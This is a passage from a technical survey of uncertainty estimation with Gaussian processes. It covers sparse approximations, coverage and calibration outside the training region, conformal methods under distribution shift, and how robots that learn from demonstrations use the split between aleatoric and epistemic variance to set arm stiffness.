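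The usual split into aleatoric and epistemic variance does not show this ignorance. By the law of total variance, the aleatoric part is the average of r(x) over its plausible values, here 0.165, and neither part includes the spread of r(x) around that average. Two models can therefore give the same aleatoric variance at a distant input, even if one value is based on good evidence about the noise and the other only on a prior with that average.

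### How approximations change the split

Exact GP regression takes time proportional to n³, so large data sets require approximations, and these can move variance between the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Inducing-point methods replace the Gram matrix K with a simpler matrix Q, computed from a small set of artificial inputs called inducing points. The diagonal of K − Q is the prior variance not captured by the inducing points at each training input.

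*Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) compares two common methods of this kind. The fully independent training conditional (FITC) adds the missing variance back to the diagonal of the covariance, where it acts like extra noise, so the fitted σ² can be too small, sometimes severely. The variational free energy method (VFE) leaves the missing variance out of the covariance but subtracts a penalty from the log likelihood, equal to the total missing variance divided by 2σ². A larger σ² reduces this penalty, so VFE tends to overestimate the noise.

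In a simplified example, the true noise variance is 0.1, the fitted curve already follows the function, and the inducing points miss a variance of 0.05 at each training input. If we adjust only the noise variance, FITC estimates it as 0.05 and VFE as 0.15. Enough well-placed inducing points make the missing variance negligible and remove the difference.

Random-feature methods distort the epistemic part instead. They approximate the kernel with M random waves, which turns the GP into a linear model with M weights. Enough data from anywhere will determine all the weights, which is why SNGP's error bars nearly vanished even far from its million training points. If the data constrain every weight about equally, then

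v ≈ s²σ²/(ns²/M + σ²)

at every input. With s² = 1, σ² = 0.1, 100 features and 10,000 measurements, this is 0.001, whereas the exact GP would return to 1 away from the data. Real data constrain some combinations of weights much less than others, so the loss is usually slower, but it continues as n grows. Researchers call it variance starvation. Inducing-point methods avoid it because they keep the exact prior variance at new inputs.

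### Remedies

The easiest precaution is to start the optimiser from several values and compare the peaks it finds. When two very different peaks have similar heights, choosing the higher one discards real uncertainty. For their seven measurements, Rasmussen and Williams suggest weighting each explanation's predictions by its posterior probability.

In the two-measurement example, suppose the measured values are −1 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. At input 2, the low-noise model predicts 0.73 and the high-noise model predicts 0.21. If both models are equally probable, the average of v is 0.520, the disagreement between the predictions adds 0.068, and the average noise variance adds 0.325, for a total of 0.913. The first two terms are epistemic and make up 64% of the total.

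Averaging reflects the uncertainty better than picking one model, but the equal weights came entirely from the prior, since the likelihoods are identical. The prior also influences the weights for different values of s² and ℓ in a fixed region. Tang, Zhang and Banerjee conclude that for such parameters "the effect of the likelihood will never overwhelm the prior". Averaging also takes a lot of computation, because each new setting of the hyperparameters requires another n³ calculation.

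A prior on the length scale can at least rule out an infinite estimate. For n noise-free measurements and a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, Karvonen and Oates prove that the most probable length scale is finite if the prior density falls faster than ℓ^(−νn). With ten measurements and ν = 5/2, that means faster than ℓ⁻²⁵, so many priors that look reasonable do not meet the condition. The log-Gaussian prior that Hvarfner and colleagues use meets it for any number of measurements. Karvonen and Oates still consider the approach rather arbitrary, because the prior determines the estimate. Their criticism is fair when the prior is a software default, but weaker when an engineer knows how quickly the quantity can change. That knowledge must come from outside the data, as it does for the norm bound B.

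Another approach gives the mean and the variance separate kernels. In *Efficient Two-Stage Gaussian Process Regression Via Automatic Kernel Search and Subsampling*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2024) first fit the mean by kernel ridge regression, then fit a zero-mean GP to the residuals. They choose each kernel by automatic search and get starting values for the hyperparameters by fitting to subsets of the data.

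Zhao and colleagues' illustration uses 30 noisy values of 3x + 2 sin(2πx), with x between −5 and 5. The 95% interval of an ordinary zero-mean GP covered 50% of the data, and that of the two-stage model covered 97%. The ordinary GP could have covered roughly 95% by treating the sine wave as extra noise, for a total noise variance of about 3, so poor optimisation may be part of the explanation. Their analysis also has a sign error. Ignoring a non-zero mean adds to the expected fit penalty, but their formula subtracts from it. Their conclusion that a wrong mean generally biases the hyperparameters does not depend on the sign.

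Away from the data, the two-stage model's v levels off at the variance of the residuals, however large the function is, because its GP is fitted only to the residuals. In the illustration, the true function reaches 30 at an input of 10. If the ridge regression used a squared-exponential kernel with a short length scale, its prediction there would be close to zero, and an error bar based on the residuals would be far too narrow. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted mean.

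The newer methods for many inputs make the fit more stable by estimating fewer hyperparameters. Hvarfner and colleagues fix s², and Tang, Muthyala and Paulson use a single length scale. Fixing s² also sets the variance far from the data by convention, and a user can change it if they have reason to expect larger values there than any in the training data.

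## Does epistemic variance follow error outside the training region?

A signal variance fixed by convention still produces definite error bars far from the data. Checking whether they match the model's real errors requires measuring the function there.

### Rise, ranking and coverage

Researchers make this comparison in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- **Rise:** the variance is higher outside the training region than inside it.
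- **Ranking:** inputs with higher variance have larger errors.
- **Coverage:** intervals with a stated probability of 95% contain the truth 95% of the time.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, suppose the true function is x² and the model has one measurement at 0, with s² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and ℓ = 1. If the measured value is exactly 0, the model predicts 0 everywhere.

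| Input | √v | 95% interval for f | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | ±0.59 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | ±1.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | ±1.94 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 9 |

The epistemic variance rises with distance from the training data, and its order matches that of the four errors. But the interval does not contain the true value at inputs 2 and 3, or at any input further out.

The sine-curve example has the opposite fault. Far from the data, its interval for the function is ±1.96, which always covers the true value because sin(x) + ½ sin(4x) never exceeds 1.5 in absolute value. But the epistemic variance v doesn't separate large errors from small ones there. It is 1 at both x = 8 and x = 9, where the errors are 1.27 and 0.08.

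Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number doesn't change their ranking or the ratio of those outside the training region to those inside, but it can move coverage anywhere between 0% and 100%. A good result for rise or ranking is therefore not evidence of good coverage. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces on atoms, uses this point to reconcile two findings. Ho, Ortner and Wang had reported that a learned uncertainty scale correlated well with errors on unfamiliar chemical compositions. The 2026 study measured coverage and got a less favourable result. The findings can both be right, because a scale can rank errors well and still give intervals that are too narrow where the model extrapolates.

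### Unfamiliar flows

A rise in epistemic variance outside the training region is the easiest property to test because the test needs only inputs from there, not true values. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on a neural network that replaces the computationally intensive molecular part of a fluid simulation. They trained the network on flow past a cylinder, which sheds a trail of vortices, and then gave it three data sets, each less like the training data than the one before. The first came from a distant part of the same flow, where the vortices are weaker. The second was Couette flow, in which the fluid between two plates changes speed linearly from one plate to the other. The third was random numbers.

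The table gives each method's AUROC for telling unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. The GP worked on the network's internal representation of each flow.

| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
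| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

The GP's nearly perfect scores are probably optimistic. Ebert and colleagues chose its length scale by searching for the value that best separated familiar from unfamiliar data, which an engineer facing an unknown shift could not do. The GP was more uncertain about Couette flow than about random numbers, even though Couette flow is simple and a network might well predict it accurately. Its variance followed distance from the training data rather than the likely size of the error.

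### Catalysts with more cobalt

Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, measured rise, coverage and prediction error on real materials. SPARC is a system for choosing laboratory experiments. One test used 462 catalysts for the oxygen evolution reaction, half of the process of splitting water. Feng and colleagues trained on the 406 with cobalt levels 1 to 3 and predicted the activity of the 56 with levels 4 to 7. A second test, on catalysts for formate oxidation, split the data along the direction in which the inputs vary most, at the 70th or 80th percentile.

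Their model combined three GPs with different kernels and gave more weight to those that predicted held-out training data well. Its variance included the disagreement between the three predictions.

The rise is the average predictive standard deviation outside the training region divided by the average inside, so it depends on how the inside average is calculated. Each measurement lowers the variance at its own input, which makes an average over the training inputs an unfairly low baseline. Feng and colleagues got a fairer baseline by predicting each training record with a model fitted without that record.

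| Test | Rise, in-sample baseline | Rise, held-out baseline | Rise, calibrated | Coverage of calibrated 90% intervals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt levels 4–7 | 1.754 | 1.731 | 2.904 | 100% | −7.743 |
| Formate, 70th percentile | 1.266 | 1.129 | 1.165 | 97.8% | 0.520 |
| Formate, 80th percentile | 1.288 | 1.138 | 1.227 | 96.7% | 0.536 |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for cobalt, but for formate oxidation, changing the baseline roughly halves the apparent rise, from 27% to 13% in the 70th-percentile test.

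The calibrated model multiplies each standard deviation by a factor between 1 and 4 that grows with distance from the training data. It then rescales all of them by one number, learned from the errors on held-out training records. The paper's table gives coverage only for these calibrated intervals, so it is hard to tell how much the calibration improved coverage.

For cobalt, the calibrated intervals contained all 56 outcomes, but the predictions were very poor, with an R² of −7.743. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test outcomes. The mean squared error was therefore 8.7 times the variance of the outcomes, and a typical error was about three times their standard deviation. Because every interval contained its outcome, a typical interval must have reached at least that far on each side. If the outcomes were roughly Gaussian, intervals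 based only on their average and spread could have covered about 90% of them while being little more than half as wide.

The formate model had a much smaller rise and much better predictions. A large rise can be an appropriate warning, as it was for cobalt, but it doesn't make the prediction more useful.

Feng and colleagues also left out one cobalt level at a time. The calibrated rise was 2.19 for the lowest level and 1.41 for the highest, but only 0.98 for level 2, which has data on both sides. The 90% intervals covered 92% of outcomes on average across the seven levels, but one of those levels contained a single catalyst. Predicting one missing level is easier than predicting four at once.

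### Coverage beyond the training range

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) compared four methods on a curve with one input: a GP, a Bayesian neural network, a repulsive ensemble and a neural network with conformal prediction. A repulsive ensemble is a set of networks trained with a penalty for being too alike. Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from errors on data kept out of training. The training inputs all came from one interval, and the test inputs extended beyond it on both sides.

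Inside the training interval, all four methods had close to the stated coverage. When Haußmann and colleagues added the test points outside it, coverage moved away from the stated level for every method. The pulls (errors divided by a stated standard deviation), which should have a standard deviation of 1, also spread out for all four. The combined results still include the well-covered points inside the interval, so coverage outside it must have been further off than their curves show.

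A larger test on real data supports the result from the synthetic curve, which is thin evidence on its own. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. The hardest tests included concrete older than any specimen in training, outdoor temperatures above the training range, and a new type of engine fault. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every data set, close to the 95% target. In the hardest tests, the 11 methods that always return an interval covered between 40% and 75% of outcomes on average, and no method was consistently better than the others.

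The methods failed in different ways. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but gave intervals that were too narrow. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range. GPs sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes. Switching to the GP kernel that did best on the training data could raise or lower coverage in the hardest tests by up to 47 percentage points, which is expected if uncertainty away from the data mostly reflects the kernel. Across methods, improvements from tuning on validation data similar to the training data were almost uncorrelated with improvements in those tests (rank correlation 0.04).

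Coverage fell most where prediction errors grew most. The intervals had not widened enough to keep up with the errors.

### Bias that the variance leaves out

Epistemic variance can miss error caused by bias. Over repeated experiments with fresh training data, the expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise variance, the variance of the prediction across experiments, and the squared bias. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true function. Jiménez and colleagues argue that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out bias, because measuring it would require knowing the true function.

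The simulation uses the function sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for inputs between 0 and 1. The function oscillates quickly near 0 and is nearly flat near 1, while the noise grows with x. Most of the inputs fall near 1. The function completes about six cycles between 0 and 0.1, but only 3% of the inputs fall there. That is three measurements out of 100 or 15 out of 500, too few for any method to trace the oscillations.

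The GP in the simulation had a squared-exponential kernel and noise that varied with the input. Its average epistemic variance was 0.008 with both 100 and 500 measurements, while the average absolute bias fell only from 0.194 to 0.172. The mean squared bias, which has the same units as a variance, was therefore at least 0.038 and 0.030, or about four to five times the epistemic variance. For inputs near 0, the GP modeled the oscillations it had missed as noise, which made its epistemic variance too small and its aleatoric variance too large.

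Some methods were overconfident, but with 100 measurements, neural networks fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and by the Laplace approximation had average epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far too high for their bias. Across the eight methods, Jiménez and colleagues found no correlation between the epistemic estimate and the bias.

Their argument needs a qualification for a GP, because v(x) is an average over the prior and so accounts for the bias that is typical under the kernel. It leaves out the extra bias that arises when the true function is atypical.

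The error can be much larger than the epistemic standard deviation even in the middle of dense data. Suppose we measure a sine wave of height 1 that repeats every 1.5 units, taking one measurement every 0.1 units over a long range, with s² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and ℓ = 1. Such a short wave is very unlikely under this kernel, so the fit shrinks its height to 0.04. The epistemic standard deviation is 0.10 everywhere, but the error reaches 0.96, and the 95% interval for the function contains the truth at only about 13% of inputs. The residuals have a variance of about 0.56, so using them to estimate the noise variance would give a value more than five times too large.

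Re-estimating the length scale would solve this case, because dense data strongly favour a shorter one. But *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) proves that estimation can leave a harmful bias even with unlimited data. The paper studies a prior very close to the squared-exponential one, with the length scale set by maximum marginal likelihood. When the true function has limited smoothness, with fine detail that fades steadily at smaller scales, the probability that the model's 95% region contains the function falls to zero as data accumulate.

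The fitted length scale is slightly too long, so the model smooths away detail larger than its stated uncertainty. Widening the uncertainty region by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the sample size restores coverage for these functions. Extremely smooth functions suit the prior better and need only a constant factor. The theorem applies to an input region completely covered by data, so coverage can fail inside the training region too.

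### What held-out data can repair

Held-out data can correct intervals that are too narrow or too wide overall. Feng and colleagues divided each held-out error by its stated standard deviation and averaged the squares. The average should be 1. If it is 4, doubling the standard deviations corrects them on average.

Conformal prediction can guarantee how often its intervals contain the outcome without assuming Gaussian errors or a correct kernel. The method fits the model on part of the data and computes its absolute errors on the rest. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95%, the 95th smallest error becomes the half-width of every interval. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the outcome if that rank is 95 or lower, which has a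 probability of 95%.

Dividing each error by the GP's standard deviation first makes the intervals wider where v(x) is larger. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) does this with leave-one-out errors, so no data has to be set aside, and obtains a similar guarantee for interpolation.

The coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs. Coverage of 95% can mean 100% on nine tenths of the inputs and 50% on the remaining tenth, which could easily be the tenth with the fewest measurements.

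Calibration can make intervals less reliable outside the range of the calibration data. Suppose we calibrate the earlier model, which predicts 0 everywhere when the true function is x², on many exact function values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The errors there are small compared with √v, so calibration narrows the interval from 1.96 standard deviations to about 1.14. Coverage between −1 and 1 is now the intended 95%, but the interval contains the truth only out to x = 0.95, whereas the original contained it out to about 1.3.

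### Guarantees under shift

The argument from ranks fails when new cases come from a different distribution from the calibration data. If a catalyst has more cobalt than any in the calibration data, the model's error on it will probably be among the largest, rather than equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues found a partial fix, which *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. It weights each calibration error by how much more common its input is among the new cases than in the calibration data. The corrected intervals have the stated coverage if the weights are known, the relation between input and outcome has not changed, and every input that can occur among the new cases could also have occurred in calibration. Extrapolation violates the last condition by definition.

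When there is too little similar data, the method gives an infinite interval. The new case gets a weight too, and the 95% interval becomes infinite if that weight exceeds 5% of the total. With 1,000 calibration cases of weight 1, this happens once an input is more than about 53 times as common among the new cases as in calibration. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method gave no finite interval for 85% of points on average, and for 98% on the data sets that required extrapolation. Using the exact weights did not produce finite intervals more often. On the concrete data, the few finite intervals it gave contained the true value only 67% of the time.

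Finite intervals with a guarantee therefore need an assumption about how errors grow with distance. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data*, fit upper and lower limits to the calibration errors as a function of distance from the centre of the training data. They use the midpoint of the two limits inside the training range and extend the upper limit beyond it. In tests on eight standard data sets with the most distant inputs held out, their method covered every outcome.

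For most of the eight data sets, full coverage came from intervals too wide to rule anything out. Chen and Ferson measure relative width by dividing the gap between their upper and lower predictions by the range that contains the middle 90% of outcomes. Always quoting that range, whatever the inputs, would give a relative width of 1. Beyond the training range, the relative width was 1.2 for a data set on yachts, 13 for concrete and 242 for ship engines.

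Calibrating on whole groups is more promising when the new case belongs to the same population as the earlier ones. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting calibration data by deployment unit, such as an engine or a sensor, because a new engine from the same fleet may be exchangeable with earlier engines even though its measurements are not exchangeable with theirs. But a 90% conformal guarantee for a new group requires at least nine earlier groups, and the cobalt data have only seven levels. Even with more levels, the guarantee would not cover a level beyond the edge of the data, because that level is always the most extreme and so is never exchangeable with the rest.

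## Using the split in robots that learn from demonstrations

A robot that learns from demonstrations rarely has enough data for guarantees of this kind. A person guides its arm through a task, often only four to seven times, and software turns the recordings into a model of the motion. The robot may have to act in states that the demonstrations didn't cover, for example when the person it works with stands somewhere new.

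Variation between demonstrations creates aleatoric uncertainty about where the robot should move. Teachers vary a motion where the exact path does not matter, perhaps at the start of a reach, and repeat it closely where it does, as when they insert a part. Unlike sensor noise, this variation therefore indicates how much the task allows the path to vary. In states far from every demonstration, most of the uncertainty is epistemic.

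### Why two standard models each miss one kind

Gaussian mixture regression (GMR) starts from a mixture model, which describes inputs and outputs together as a sum of Gaussian components. The input might be the time or the position of a person's hand, and the output the position of the robot's hand. Within one component, the covariance of the output given the input is

Σₒₒ − ΣₒᵢΣᵢᵢ⁻¹Σᵢₒ,

where the subscripts o and i mark the output and input blocks of the component's covariance matrix. The input itself does not appear in this formula. It affects only the predicted mean and the weight of each component. Far from the data, one component usually has nearly all the weight, so the prediction keeps that component's covariance at any distance. If input and output both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the predicted variance is 0.19 at an input of 0 and still 0.19 at an input of 100.

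A standard GP has the opposite fault. Its v(x) grows with distance from the data, but it fits a single noise variance to the whole task, so it cannot show that the teacher was more careful at the end than at the beginning. GPs with heteroscedastic noise can represent both kinds of uncertainty. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (Silvério, Huang and colleagues, 2019) argues that they need a separate model for each output, which makes correlations between outputs hard to learn.

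### Kernelized movement primitives

A kernelized movement primitive (KMP) combines the two methods. In *Kernelized Movement Primitives*, Huang, Rozo and colleagues (2017) first use GMR to summarise the demonstrations by a mean and a covariance matrix at each of N inputs. They then fit a Gaussian distribution over smooth curves to these N reference points using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A penalty with weight λ keeps the curves simple.

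The predicted mean is kₓᵀ(K + λΣ)⁻¹μ, where μ lists the reference means and Σ is a block-diagonal matrix of the reference covariances. The predicted covariance is

(N/λ) [k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + λΣ)⁻¹kₓ],

with every kernel value multiplied by an identity matrix that has one row per output.

Apart from the factor N/λ, this is a GP's posterior variance with noise λΣ. A GP would treat the N reference points as separate measurements, so its variance would shrink as N grew. The factor N/λ cancels this shrinkage, which would be wrong here because the modeller chooses N, and sampling the same summary at more inputs adds no information.

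Huang and colleagues derive that factor by differentiating a determinant with a rule that holds only for square matrices, which here means a single basis function per output. Most kernels correspond to many basis functions, so the formula does not generally minimise the mismatch that the derivation starts from. The formula's behaviour near the data and far from them is a better reason to use it.

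### The two limits

Suppose first that all N reference points and the new input lie well within one length scale. Every kernel value is then about s². For one output whose variance is r at every reference point, the bracket is the posterior variance of a single number measured N times with noise variance λr, which is s²λr/(λr + Ns²). Multiplying by N/λ gives

1/(1/r + λ/(Ns²)).

If s²N/λ is much larger than r, the demonstrated variance, the result is close to r. With several outputs, the inverse of the predicted covariance is the average of the inverse reference covariances plus (λ/(Ns²))I. The most precise points have the most influence on this average, so if half the points have variance 0.01 and half have variance 1, the result is about 0.02.

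Far from all reference points, kₓ goes to zero and the covariance tends to

(s²N/λ) I,

which contains nothing from the demonstrations except the number of points used to summarise them.

Real motions usually extend over many length scales, and the near limit then needs a correction. If the reference points form ten equal clusters, each many length scales from the others, only a tenth of the points contribute at any one place. The formula still multiplies by N, so it returns about ten times the demonstrated variance.

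The far value is a tuning choice. Silvério and colleagues use one λ for the mean and another for the covariance, so they can change the far value without changing the predicted motion. In their one-dimensional example, N and the covariance's λ are both 750, so the far value is 1. In their robot experiment, N is 500 and λ is 1, so the far value is 500. If positions are in metres, that is a standard deviation of 22 metres, far beyond the arm's reach. It makes sense as a signal that the model has no data there, but not as a realistic measure of uncertainty about where the robot's hand should be.

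Their length scale also needs converting, because they write the squared-exponential kernel as s² exp(−d²/l). Their l equals 2ℓ² and has the units of a squared distance, so doubling ℓ multiplies l by four. In the robot experiment, l = 0.1 corresponds to ℓ = 0.22 metres.

### A robot that yields when unsure

Silvério and colleagues use the inverse of the KMP covariance to set how strongly the robot corrects deviations from its trajectory. Their controller, a linear quadratic regulator, computes the forces that minimise a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared forces. The inverse covariance is the weight on the errors, so the robot corrects them less strongly when the covariance is large.

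In one direction, if the robot's hand is treated as a one-kilogram mass and the only errors penalised are in position, the stiffness is 1/√(R × variance), where R is the weight on force. With R set to 0.01, the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre where the demonstrations had a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 100 where it was 10 cm. Far from the demonstrations, where the variance is 500, the stiffness is 0.45 and a light push moves the arm. The robot therefore yields when either kind of uncertainty is high.

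They tested this on a task in which a person hands the robot a paint roller and the two then paint a wooden board together. One KMP learned the handover from seven demonstrations and another learned the painting strokes from five. Both predict the position of the robot's hand from the position of the person's hand. The robot averages the commands from the two models, weighting each by its inverse covariance.

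During the handover, the force on the robot closely followed the handover model. The arm was soft at first and stiffened as it neared the meeting point, where the demonstrations agreed. During a painting stroke, the force followed the painting model. Between the two tasks, the person's hand was far from both sets of demonstrations, both variances were high, and the arm was so soft that the person could move it freely.

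The start of the handover was the hardest moment for this scheme. The demonstrations varied widely there, so the handover model had a high variance even though it was the right model to follow. Its variance still stayed below that of the painting model, which had no data there. Silvério and colleagues note that one could increase N if the handover model's variance were not the lower of the two. The switch between tasks therefore works only if a model's variance far from its data exceeds any variation a teacher might show.

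The experiment shows that the mechanism can carry out a complete task. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the paper reports no failure rates and does not compare the controller with one that ignores either kind of uncertainty.

A single matrix also represents both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose all 500 reference points were at one hand position. With the settings of the painting task, a variance of 0.1 could mean either that the demonstrations varied with a standard deviation of 32 cm, or that they agreed to within 1 cm and the person's hand is now 3 mm from that position. Silvério and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate the two kinds explicitly. They suggest making the variance far from the data too large to be mistaken for variation in the demonstrations. That helps far from the data, but it also makes the variance rise at smaller distances, where the two kinds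 are hardest to tell apart.

### Separating the two parts

Knauer, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive incremental learning of generalizable skills with local trajectory modulation*, split the covariance explicitly. Leaving out the overall factor, their split amounts to subtracting and adding back the variance that exact reference points would remove:

[k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ] + [kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ − kₓᵀ(K + λΣ)⁻¹kₓ].

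The first bracket, which Knauer and colleagues call epistemic, is the variance that would remain if every reference point were exact. It depends only on the kernel and on where the reference points lie. The second bracket, which they call aleatoric, is the variance added by the spread of the demonstrations. They write it in the equivalent form kₓᵀ(K + K(λΣ)⁻¹K)⁻¹kₓ.

These labels do not match the usual ones for a GP. Knauer and colleagues describe the first bracket as the variance that GP regression predicts, but this is true only for noise-free data. With noise, v(x) is the sum of both brackets, so both would usually count as epistemic. In the one-observation model, the brackets are the two epistemic parts of the three-way division suggested by Young's work.

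The second bracket must be multiplied by N/λ to estimate the variation among demonstrations. With the settings of Knauer and colleagues, that factor would be 500, but they use 1. Near the data, their aleatoric term is therefore much smaller than the variation among demonstrations, and closer to the uncertainty in the average motion. The second bracket also shrinks with distance from the data, so if stiffness were based on its inverse alone, the arm would be stiffest where there are no data.

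Their rule for the stiffness avoids this by switching between the two terms:

w (δₑΣₑ)⁻¹ + (1 − w)(δₐΣₐ)⁻¹.

Here Σₑ and Σₐ are the epistemic and aleatoric parts, and δₑ and δₐ are scaling factors. The weight w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the epistemic variance passes a threshold. Knauer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0015, δₑ at 1,000 and δₐ at 1. They also add a small constant to each matrix before inverting it, which limits the stiffness.

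The robot's test task was to move the inner ring of a ball bearing from one box to another. After four demonstrations, the researchers mounted a camera on the robot's hand to check the result, so the robot had to move upwards after placing the ring, which it had not done in any demonstration. The model's input was time, scaled so that every demonstration ran from 0 to 1, and the new movement came after 1.

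Past the end of the demonstrations, the predicted position drifts towards the prior mean of zero, which is unrelated to the task. When the stiffness came from the undivided covariance, the arm stayed stiff long enough to push against the box. With the new rule, the forces were negligible, and a user could guide the arm upwards to teach the missing movement. If the signal variance is 1, the formulas put the switch only about 2% of the task's duration after the demonstrations end. A longer kernel length scale also made the undivided covariance react more slowly, but it affected the new rule much less.

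This comparison tests more than the split, because the baseline had neither the threshold nor the thousandfold scaling. But adding a threshold to the undivided covariance would not be equivalent, because it would also make the arm go limp wherever the demonstrations varied enough.

### A separate variance for each direction

In an ordinary KMP, the epistemic part is the same in every direction, because the kernel is a single number multiplied by the identity matrix (a separable kernel). If someone knocks the arm sideways, the model becomes as uncertain about moving forwards as about moving sideways.

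Mühlbauer, Sachtler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors*, replace the single number with a diagonal matrix. In ordinary coordinates, with squared-exponential kernels, the entry for direction p is

s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) exp(−dₚ²/(2ℓₚ²)),

where d is the total distance between the inputs and dₚ is their difference in direction p alone. The inputs and outputs must have matching dimensions, as they do when the model predicts a robot's velocity from its current pose.

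With one reference point of variance 0.1, s² = N = λ = 1, ℓ = 0.6 and ℓₚ = 0.3, moving 0.3 units sideways raises the predicted variance to 0.74 for sideways velocity but only 0.29 for forward velocity. A separable kernel with ℓ = 0.3 gives 0.67 for both.

The difference matters when a second controller can take over. Mühlbauer and colleagues combine the learned motion with a stabilising policy, which always moves towards the nearest demonstrated pose and has a fixed variance. Each policy's weight is its inverse covariance, so the stabilising policy gains influence as the epistemic variance grows. With a stabilising variance of 0.1, the learned motion in this example has 26% of the weight in the forward direction under the diagonal kernel and 13% under the separable one.

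In their robot test, a robot learned from four demonstrations to carry a ring from one place to another. They started it in the middle of the path but turned by −0.7 radians, about 40 degrees, around the vertical axis. The robot corrected the rotation at a similar rate with both kernels. With the diagonal kernel, it accelerated sooner along the main direction of travel, because the rotation error had less effect on the variance in that direction.

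Whether moving on is a good idea depends on the task. The diagonal kernel assumes that an error in one direction has little bearing on the right velocity in the others. This is reasonable for a ring in open space, but it could be wrong if a turned gripper would hit something that a straight one would miss. The demonstrations would not show this problem if the teacher had never turned the gripper. The kernel also cannot represent correlations between errors in different directions, a limitation that Mühlbauer and colleagues plan to address with other matrix-valued kernels.

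In another test, they compared a KMP with a mixture model after cutting sections out of the demonstrations. In the gaps, the KMP's variance rose, which a controller could use to make the arm less stiff. The mixture model's variance stayed low, as the formula for its covariance would suggest. With such a model, the stabilising policy would never take over, and Mühlbauer and colleagues expect errors to keep growing after a disturbance.

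The KMP's advantage depends on where its reference points lie. They come from a mixture model, so if someone spread them evenly over the whole range, including the gaps, the KMP would underestimate uncertainty in the gaps, as the mixture model does.

### When the two kinds call for different responses

Making the arm less stiff is a reasonable first response to either kind of uncertainty, but what the robot should do next depends on the kind. Where the demonstrations varied (aleatoric uncertainty), the predicted motion is an average of motions that worked, so the robot can usually continue and let a person or an obstacle push it off that average. Far from the demonstrations (epistemic uncertainty), the prediction is mostly the prior mean. Following it with a less stiff arm is safer, but the motion still won't be useful.

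Tolerating variation can also make a motion easier to adapt. With the method in *A Non-parametric Skill Representation with Soft Null Space Projectors for Fast Generalization* (Silvério and Huang, 2022), a user can push a learned path towards a new target. The same push bends the path more where the demonstrations varied more. In the paper's example of drawing the letter A, the direction of the bend also depends on the direction in which the demonstrations differed. Epistemic variance should not have this effect, because a lack of demonstrations does not show that the robot may move anywhere.

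If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average path leads straight into the obstacle. The variance there is large, but a single Gaussian cannot express that the two separate paths are acceptable and the space between them is not.

Where demonstrations are missing, returning to familiar states is often the best available response, but it may not complete the task. Girgin, Pignat and colleagues (2020), in *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model*, also combine a learned policy with a stabilising controller. In their simulation, a point had to reach a goal among obstacles, and some paths diverged under the learned policy alone. The stabilising controller made these paths more stable, but they still ran into obstacles. The robot needed more demonstrations where its epistemic uncertainty was high.

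Their model shows that a mixture model can provide both kinds of uncertainty if it is Bayesian. Within each component, the aleatoric part is the same at every input, and the epistemic part equals the aleatoric part multiplied by m²/ν, where m is the distance from the component's centre in standard deviations and ν grows with the amount of data. With ν = 10, the two parts are equal at about 3.2 standard deviations. Unlike the KMP's covariance, the epistemic part keeps growing beyond that distance, as it does for a GP with a linear kernel.

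Other researchers also use only the epistemic part to decide when to ask for help. In *Active Learning of Bayesian Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (Kulak, Girgin and colleagues, 2021), a robot that pours liquid requests the demonstration it is most uncertain about, and uses the aleatoric part to control its stiffness. In *Active Incremental Learning of Robot Movement Primitives* (Maeda, Ewerton and colleagues, 2017), the robot judges whether its existing skill suits an unseen task, then either generalises the skill or asks to be taught. Asking works only when a teacher is available and the robot can wait. In the middle of a shared task, the robot may have to stop or go limp before it asks.

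Low variation can also mislead. Knauer and colleagues gave all four demonstrations on the same table, so the height of the motion barely varied. Their model learns the motion relative to each box and weights the two predictions by inverse covariance, so it treated the constant height as a strict requirement of both boxes. When they lowered the second box, the compromise between the two predictions was too low to lift the ring out of the first box, and the robot hit the box.

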